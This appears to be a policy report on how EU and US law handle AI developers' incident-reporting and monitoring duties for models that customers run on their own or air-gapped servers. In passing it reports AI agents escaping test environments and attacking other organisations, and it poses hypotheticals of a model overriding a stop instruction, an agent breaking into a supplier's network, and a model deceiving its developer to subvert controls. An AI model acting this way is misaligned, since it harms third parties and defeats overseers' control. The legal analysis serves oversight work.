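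A developer keeps its role under the EU's AI Act when it gives a customer a copy of its model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list copying a model onto a customer's infrastructure as one way of placing it on the market, along with offering it over a network or uploading it for download. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

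The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance harder than expected. National Law Review reports that the duties for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which the Act classes as high-risk, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, but that the timetable for general-purpose models did not change. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

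Before December 2027, the developer must report any serious incident it learns of involving the bank's loan system, but the bank does not yet have a deployer's duties to keep logs and report incidents.

### Deadlines for the developer

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the deadlines in days. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show this another way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

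| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was a cause. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Anthropic's investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign took ten days, so under these rules a first report on the intrusions might have been due about halfway through.

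The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. For example, an employee of the Milan bank might use the model on the bank's servers to break into another company's network. If the victim notices after 40 days, and investigators need another 50 to trace the attack to the bank's model and tell the developer, the developer's report is not due until day 95. A developer that hosted the model might have noticed the attack in the first week.

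If the bank kept its logs for 30 days, the period that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards uses for hosted models, it would have deleted the relevant ones before the victim noticed anything. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of it, so they ask developers to set up ways of recording it beforehand. A developer without access to the bank's servers would have to persuade the bank to keep the records.

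The final report should include an analysis of the cause, including the prompts that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. Under the Code, the developer need only provide this to the best of its knowledge, and may record what it does not yet know. Demanding more would be unreasonable, since a developer cannot hand over prompts it has never seen. The drawback is that a developer has less to report if it learns less about its customers.

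### What customers must pass on

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor each system and keep the logs it generates for at least six months, as far as those logs are under their control. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

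In Article 26, "provider" means the system's provider, not the model's. If the loan system starts rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin, the bank must tell the software company that built the system, and that company must tell a national authority. Neither has to tell the model's developer, even if the fault is in the model and affects a hundred other banks. If the bank built the system itself, it reports directly to the authority.

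The software company's deadline is normally 15 days. Financial firms have a partial exemption because they already report major computer failures and attacks under a separate EU law on digital resilience. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that these firms must file an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. The European Commission (2025) published that draft guidance in September 2025, and it does not cover model developers' separate duty. The Commission issued a reporting template for them two months later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

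Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems, which leaves out many of the uses a developer would most want to know about. A programming assistant is not normally high-risk. If the bank's employee had used one for the break-in, the bank would have had no duty under Article 26 to keep the logs or report the attack.

The 2026 amendments strengthened the flow of information in the opposite direction. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must now agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also tell that company about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. These rules help the bank understand the model but give the developer little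 information about what the bank does with it. The two could easily add a clause to their agreement requiring the bank to report incidents to the developer. The Code does not require developers to insist on one, which seems a missed opportunity.

### Monitoring a model that the developer cannot see

Developers that sign the Code must also monitor their models after release to check whether the risks are still acceptable. Samwald and colleagues list 11 example methods. Only two clearly require observing the model in use: analysing its inputs and outputs while protecting privacy, and monitoring reasoning that the model does not show to users. The others include collecting users' feedback, paying people who find flaws, providing anonymous reporting channels, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. A developer could do all of these for a model on an air-gapped network,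 although it might not learn much about that network.

To identify serious incidents, developers must also review sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers. They must tell customers and other outsiders about any channels for reporting incidents directly. These requirements are sensible. Journalists, for example, exposed the Israeli military's use of Azure, and the makers of ChatBIT described their work in a research paper. But a developer that relies on such sources will usually learn about cases late, and only about those that somebody chose to make public.

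The Code requires a developer to monitor its model in systems the developer itself offers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but has no matching rule for other companies' products. Monitoring ChatGPT could reveal a fault that isolated copies share, like GPT-4o's sycophancy, but it would not reveal misuse of those copies.

The Code requires developers to account for what they may not be able to see or control after release. Before releasing a model, a developer must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must describe the developer's uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case someone switches off or gets around its safeguards. So a developer planning to put a powerful model on customers' servers should, in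 principle, need better evidence of safety than one that keeps the model on its own servers, though the Code does not specify how much better.

It is unclear how long monitoring must continue. Samwald and colleagues define monitoring as lasting until the developer stops making the model available on the market, but a bank could keep running its copy for years after that. The duty to track serious incidents probably lasts longer, because it covers the model's whole lifecycle, which the European Commission defines to include use.

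### Keeping track of copies

The Code's security rules give the developer of a closed model some visibility. The developer must keep a register of every device and location where it stores the weights, encrypt the weights, and use confidential computing where appropriate. NVIDIA's design for customers' data centres would satisfy much of this. The register should at least show that the bank had a copy of the model, though it would not record what the bank asked it.

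These measures protect "unreleased" weights, and the security commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. A developer would therefore have only a weak argument that the measures stop applying once it has delivered a copy to a bank.

A more important exception to the Code's security rules covers any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If the gap stays that small, those rules could stop applying to a closed model about a year after its release, while many customers are still running it.

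### Outside evaluators

Developers must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can connect over a network, use hardware the developer supplies, download published weights, or have what the Code calls "on-premise access (including transport)". This last option seems to mean visiting the developer, and it does not give evaluators a right to enter a customer's data centre.

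The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators could therefore find and publicise a dangerous flaw that also affects the bank's copy, but they would not discover that the bank had fine-tuned its copy or removed a classifier.

### Open-weight models

The Act exempts some free and open-source models from certain paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model must still monitor it and report serious incidents, even though the developer may not know who has downloaded the model.

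The Code deals with this mainly through requirements the developer must meet before release. Safeguards must suit the planned method of distribution and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The Code suggests withholding the weights at first and widening access in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. If the risks later become unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, although nobody can recall published weights.

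### When someone who alters a model becomes its provider

A customer that fine-tunes a model on its own servers can change the model's behaviour a great deal with very little training. The European Commission considers the customer the provider of the altered model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission uses computation as an indication of this, and a customer normally becomes a provider if its changes take more than a third as much computation as the original training.

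Suppose that the developer trained the bank's model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is

5 × 10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

If the bank fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10²² operations, its share of the original computation is

2 × 10²² / (5 × 10²⁵) = 0.0004, or 0.04%

The bank would need about 830 times as much training to reach the threshold, even if its fine-tuning removed all of the model's refusals.

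Cursor's Composer 2 is one of the few known cases that would probably pass the test. Cursor says about a quarter of the computation behind the model came from Kimi. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Kimi's original training, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, Cursor is probably the provider of a general-purpose model there. It would have to report serious incidents only if Composer 2 also counted as a model with systemic risk.

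If a customer neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the developer used, the guidelines set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A bank that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to alter the model in the example would become its provider in that case, but not if the developer had disclosed the original figure.

The European Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly, in ways that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen. It chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more computation when the model is larger, so a fixed limit would treat the same work differently depending on the model's size. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that most companies that fine-tune models fall below the high threshold, which the Commission presents as support for innovation.

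The test is also easy to apply, because a hospital can estimate the computation used in fine-tuning from the size of the model and the amount of data. If the test were instead based on how much fine-tuning had changed the model's risks, the hospital might have to hire safety specialists just to find out whether the law applied.

The main objection is that computation measures how much training someone did but not what the model learned. The Commission itself calls computation "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) also criticizes the term "significant change" as not specific enough.

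The objection is convincing when a modification removes safeguards. A model that readily helps with cyberattacks poses a different risk from one that refuses, even if the two are otherwise almost identical. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. But the guidelines give no example of this, and a company that removed a model's refusals could plausibly claim that it had not become the provider.

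The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. This fits the Code's requirement that safeguards withstand fine-tuning attacks and gives the developer a reason to test for those effects before release. It does not help the developer find out whether a customer has altered a particular copy.

For AI systems, the Act's test is purpose instead. If the bank started using a general office assistant to decide who gets a loan, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system even if it did no training, but it would not become the provider of the model.

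### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, and require them to reduce risks or recall a model. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

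In October the European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their AI agents had got out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

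The companies may argue that the Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, and said this had happened when agents attacked Hugging Face. These incidents happened during tests, which a developer is well placed to record, and both companies told the Commission about them before the public found out, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If something similar happened on a bank's servers, the developer might have no record of it to report.

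The Commission's powers are also less useful there. The Commission supervises the model's developer, but national authorities supervise most deployers and, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, remain responsible for financial institutions. If the Commission demanded the developer's records of what happened at the Milan bank, it might receive little more than a contract and a delivery date. The bank would have the useful logs, so the Commission would probably need an Italian authority's help. A recall order would also depend on the bank's cooperation, unless the developer could withhold a decryption key.

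The Commission has confirmed that putting a model on a customer's servers counts as placing it on the market, but it does not appear to have explained how much monitoring is enough after that. The 2026 amendments recognise that developers have different amounts of control, but only in connection with new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

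The preamble to the amendments suggests that providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a website, could monitor for misuse and offer ways to report it. When someone gets around a safeguard, any corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, including as open source. The ban on supplying unsafe systems covers only those that are meant to produce such material or can foreseeably produce it without significant technical modification. The Commission could make a similar distinction in guidance on monitoring, expecting more of developers that host their models and requiring other developers to get reports from customers.

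### Military and national-security use

The Act does not apply to AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. If a European army ran Gemini on an air-gapped network to plan operations, it would have no duty under the Act to keep logs or report incidents. The exclusion would not apply if a civilian ministry used the same system to process benefit claims, because the use would no longer be exclusively military.

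This exclusion refers to systems, not models, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model to both banks and armies keeps its duties as the model's provider. It is less clear whether the developer would have to report an incident in the army's excluded system, or whether a model made only for national-security customers, like Claude Gov, would also be excluded. The Act also does not affect member states' powers over national security, so the Commission would probably be reluctant to insist that the duties apply in either case.

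The location of the servers makes little difference to the military exclusion. The Israeli military's archive was stored in the Netherlands, but the Act would probably not have covered AI tools that an intelligence unit used exclusively for military purposes. Police forces have no such general exclusion, but Article 26 allows them to leave out sensitive operational data when they inform a provider about a problem with a high-risk system.

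## American incident reporting, licence revocation and liability

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. A developer's duties after release come from a few state laws and the general law on negligence and defective products. The main state laws on frontier models (the most powerful ones) are California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

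### Who must report, and when

California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions.

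A bank or hospital that runs a frontier model has no duty to report under either law. On the most natural reading, fine-tuning its copy would not change this unless the organisation itself used more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to support a reasonable belief that it has |
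| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Suppose a chemical plant in New York runs a Californian developer's model on an isolated network. On 1 March 2027 the model overrides an instruction to stop, and a worker is hurt. On 10 April one of the plant's engineers sends the developer an extract from the logs, and on 1 May the developer finishes investigating. Neither state's reporting period starts on the day of the injury. If the extract was convincing, New York's deadline is 13 April. California's is 25 April if the developer "discovered" the incident when the extract arrived, or 16 May if it did so only when the investigation ended.

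New York's wording is better because a developer cannot gain time by leaving an investigation open. But the developer still has to receive the facts, and neither law requires the plant to send them.

### Which incidents a developer could notice

Both laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to, alteration of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury. If the model runs on an isolated network, the developer would get no alert. The customer might discover a theft and tell the developer, but the thief could run the stolen copy anywhere, and somebody would still have to connect it to the injury. An alteration that the developer's licence allows would not count, because it is authorised.

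Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If the attackers had used a model on their own server, its developer would hear of the event but might not know the model was involved until investigators found the machine.

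Loss of control that kills or injures someone is also reportable, and the accident at the chemical plant would probably qualify. Isolation makes such accidents less likely, but the model may still control machinery on the same network. The plant would know about the injury, but it might blame an operator or the surrounding software and never tell the developer.

The remaining kind of reportable incident requires no injury, which makes it the most useful as an early warning. A report is required when a model deceives the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. On an isolated network, the developer may have no monitoring for the model to subvert. A model that hid its actions from the plant's engineers would not meet this definition, which covers only deception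 of the developer. A classifier supplied with the model would presumably count as one of the developer's controls, but only the plant's engineers could see the model getting around it.

Even a developer that could see everything its models did would have few incidents it had to report. Had SB 53 been in force during the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, Anthropic would probably have had no duty to report it, because nobody is known to have been hurt and people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that recent assessments suggest American state laws may also be ill-equipped for events like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

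Both laws exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so they mostly do not cover government use. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Anthropic would therefore have filed few reports about Claude on the Pentagon's networks even if it had been able to see the model there.

Members of the public can report incidents too, so the engineer at the plant could write directly to either state. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only a frontier developer's own safety staff, so the engineer would have to rely on general employment law.

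Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. A developer could promise in its framework to collect incident reports from every customer that runs its model, but neither law requires this promise, and the developer could be fined for breaking it. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements and might require developers to collect these reports.

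### Revoking a licence when the software is on the licensee's servers

California's AI Transparency Act, or SB 942, deals more directly with customers that alter a system. It requires generative AI providers to include a hidden label that marks content as AI-generated. Where feasible, the label identifies the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

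According to Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, a provider that licenses its system to another company must contractually require the licensee to keep the system capable of adding the label. If the provider discovers that the licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer add the label, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system.

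If an advertising agency runs a licensed image generator on its own servers and a programmer deletes the labelling code because it slows the system down, the agency has broken its contract. But the developer has no duty to revoke the licence while it does not know about the breach. Jones Day's *California Enacts AI Transparency Law Requiring Disclosures for AI Content* (2024) describes public lawsuits only against licensees that keep using a system after its developer has revoked the licence, so the state may be unable to sue the agency until the developer finds out and revokes the licence.

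If a journalist then noticed that one of the agency's pictures had no label, the developer might become suspicious, but someone could have stripped the label afterwards, or the agency could have made the picture with another generator. The developer could ask to inspect the software if its contract allowed that.

Now suppose one of the agency's employees sends the developer the altered code at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The developer must revoke the licence by 9 a.m. on Friday. It could do this by email, but the generator would keep working until the agency switched it off. If the agency refused, the state attorney general or a city or county attorney could ask a court to order it to stop. If the developer missed its own deadline, it could be fined up to $5,000 a day, or up to $150,000 for a 30-day delay.

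Encrypted weights would make the law much easier to enforce if the approved software image included the labelling code, because the generator would not start without that code. If the agency found another way to avoid the label on an air-gapped network, the generator could keep running until its key expired. With open weights, revocation has very little effect, because the developer doesn't know whom to notify.

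### The shutdown duty that California rejected

SB 942 requires developers to revoke licences but not to withdraw the software. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as less strict.

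SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The final text defined this as stopping the training and all models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A copy on a customer's isolated server would therefore have fallen outside the duty. This was reasonable, since the developer could not have stopped such a copy, but it also meant that a developer could have narrowed its duty by giving up control of its models.

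SB 1047 would also have made developers liable for some of the harm their models caused. SB 53 contains neither provision. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, ended one message about SB 53 with "No liability." However, SB 53 does not remove existing liability, so victims can still sue on other grounds.

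### Can a developer reduce its duties by choosing not to see?

These laws seem to give developers a reason to prefer ignorance. The argument goes as follows:

1. Some of a developer's duties begin only when it knows about a problem.
2. A developer usually cannot learn about problems with a model on a customer's isolated servers.
3. The developer decides whether to offer its model in that form.
4. So a developer can reduce its duties by choosing not to see.

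A court could read "discovering" in SB 53, California's incident-reporting law, and "knows" in SB 942, its licence-revocation law, as requiring actual knowledge. A developer would then have no duty to act on what it had not found out. The law usually addresses this problem through constructive knowledge, which means treating people as knowing what they reasonably should have found out. New York's "reasonable belief" test for incident reporting goes partway, but it considers only facts the developer has actually learned.

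American courts also sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but usually only when someone strongly suspected a particular fact and avoided confirming it. A developer that ignored three complaints about the advertising agency would have a weak defence, much weaker than that of a developer that never collected logs from any customer because its customers wanted privacy.

The argument is weaker when a victim sues for compensation. A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and not knowing about a problem is a poor excuse if a careful developer would have checked. Supplying a dangerous model with no way to detect misuse could be careless. But the victim would have to prove that the carelessness caused the harm, and the best evidence might be in the customer's logs. The developer could also blame the customer. The RAISE Act expressly leaves this defence open, and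 Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, note that developers can distinguish what they controlled from what third parties did.

Monitoring can even make a lawsuit more dangerous for the developer, because its records may show warnings that its staff missed. Suppose that there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a customer's misuse causes $200 million of damage, and that monitoring would prevent half of these cases. Suppose also that courts would make the developer pay in 30% of cases if it had not monitored the model, and in 80% if it had. The developer's expected cost per year is

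without monitoring: 0.001 × 0.3 × $200 million = $60,000

with monitoring: 0.0005 × 0.8 × $200 million = $80,000

In this example, which uses invented numbers, monitoring halves the damage but costs the developer more than not monitoring, even before the developer pays anyone to read the alerts. If courts hold developers liable in more than 40% of the unmonitored cases, the developer has a financial incentive to monitor. Nobody knows what the real numbers would be, because courts have hardly begun to decide such cases.

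Product liability depends less on what the developer knew. In many states, a maker must pay for harm caused by certain kinds of product defect, however careful it was. It is unsettled whether an AI model is a product, but a copy delivered to a customer looks more like one than access to a hosted service does. A developer that delivered copies to avoid one set of duties might therefore expose itself to another. It would probably argue that the customer had altered the copy, which might be hard to check. LawAI told Congress that existing liability law will work well for AI in some respects, but in others could penalise the wrong people and leave victims uncompensated.

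Duties that apply before release also limit how much a developer benefits from not knowing what its model does afterwards. SB 53 counts supplying a model for someone else to use, modify or copy as deploying it, so the law covers copies delivered to customers. A large developer's framework must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy. If those safeguards include watching for suspicious patterns of use, the developer cannot honestly rely on them for a model on an isolated network. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

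A developer must publish a risk summary when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. If it hosts a model for six months and then offers the same model to customers to run on their own servers, it may not have to publish another summary, even though it is giving up some of its safeguards.

Protecting privacy is a legitimate reason for all these arrangements, and usually reason enough. A developer that wanted to avoid duties might sign the same contract as one that wanted to please a hospital, and Microsoft's promise not to read its customers' files limited its reviews regardless of why it made the promise. The timing also counts against the idea that developers chose these arrangements to avoid duties. Google announced air-gapped Gemini five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic started insisting on 30 days of records in June 2026, when SB 53 was already in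 force, and expected to lose business as a result.

SB 53's fines are also too small, and the incidents it covers too rare, to have much influence on what a large developer sells. The incentive to avoid learning about incidents would matter more if future laws attached heavy damages to what a developer knew. Legislators could weaken that incentive by extending SB 942's approach and making developers contractually require customers to report serious incidents to them. Dishonest customers would still not report, but developers could no longer arrange for honest customers to stay silent.

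### What Congress is considering

None of the federal proposals is law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table adds two proposals that matter for models on customers' servers. Its third column is partly inferred from summaries of the proposals.

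| Proposal | What it would do | Copies that customers run | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside developers; make developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Tests come before delivery; reach of the liability is unclear | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before release, with independent evaluators | Approval comes before delivery | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff |
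| FRONTIER Act, revised | Use independent evaluators; set no binding federal safety standards | Lightest duties for companies that only use AI, in the original bill | Original in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers keep the ability to shut systems down | Possibly covered if the developer licenses them | In committee |
| Trump America AI Act | Create negligence and strict liability claims against developers | Customers that substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system count as developers | Discussion draft from March |

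The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change developers' incentive not to know what their models do, because the draft's liability rule, as Hashim and colleagues summarise it, does not depend on what the developer knew. If a bank asks an AI agent on its own servers to test the bank's defences and the agent breaks into a supplier's network instead, the developer might have to pay the supplier even though it could not have foreseen the attack. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline on 19 November that also included incident reporting and civil penalties.

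If a bank employee had ordered the break-in, the action would have been intended, so the rule would seemingly not apply. Neither the announcement nor the summary specifies whether it matters who runs the model. If the liability also covers models on customers' servers, developers would have a strong reason to demand logs from customers or to refuse to supply agents to isolated networks. Victims might have to wait to rely on the rule, because most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

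The AI Kill Switch Act could require developers to be able to stop copies running in customers' environments, a problem SB 1047 avoided. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill covers systems offered to third parties, which could include a copy licensed to a bank. If so, the developer would need something like expiring keys. It could hardly deliver a model to an air-gapped network without them, so the Pentagon would presumably want an exception.

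Open-weight models might also escape the bill, because a developer that gives its weights away may not earn enough from them. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, when offered to others, earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the Trump America AI Act, is clearer about customers. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that a developer and customer who both contributed to a harm would be jointly liable, which normally lets a victim recover the full amount from either. The EU normally judges a customer's changes to a model by how much computation they used. Under Blackburn's approach, a company that removed a model's refusals with a few hours of fine-tuning could count as a developer if a court considered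 the change substantial. This seems fairer to the original developer, but the victim would still need to discover that the company had changed the model.

Other proposals would make lawsuits easier in general. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for failing to use reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer that had supplied a model to isolated networks would then have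 to justify its lack of monitoring even if nothing had gone wrong.

Anthropic has offered lawmakers a narrower bill of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the bill would let a federal judge halt a model at the Commerce Department's request, but only to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's.

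Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects them to find it hard to regulate AI, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. States may act sooner. Tam's overview of the new rules, *United States*, notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation. These include ongoing oversight requirements for developers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).
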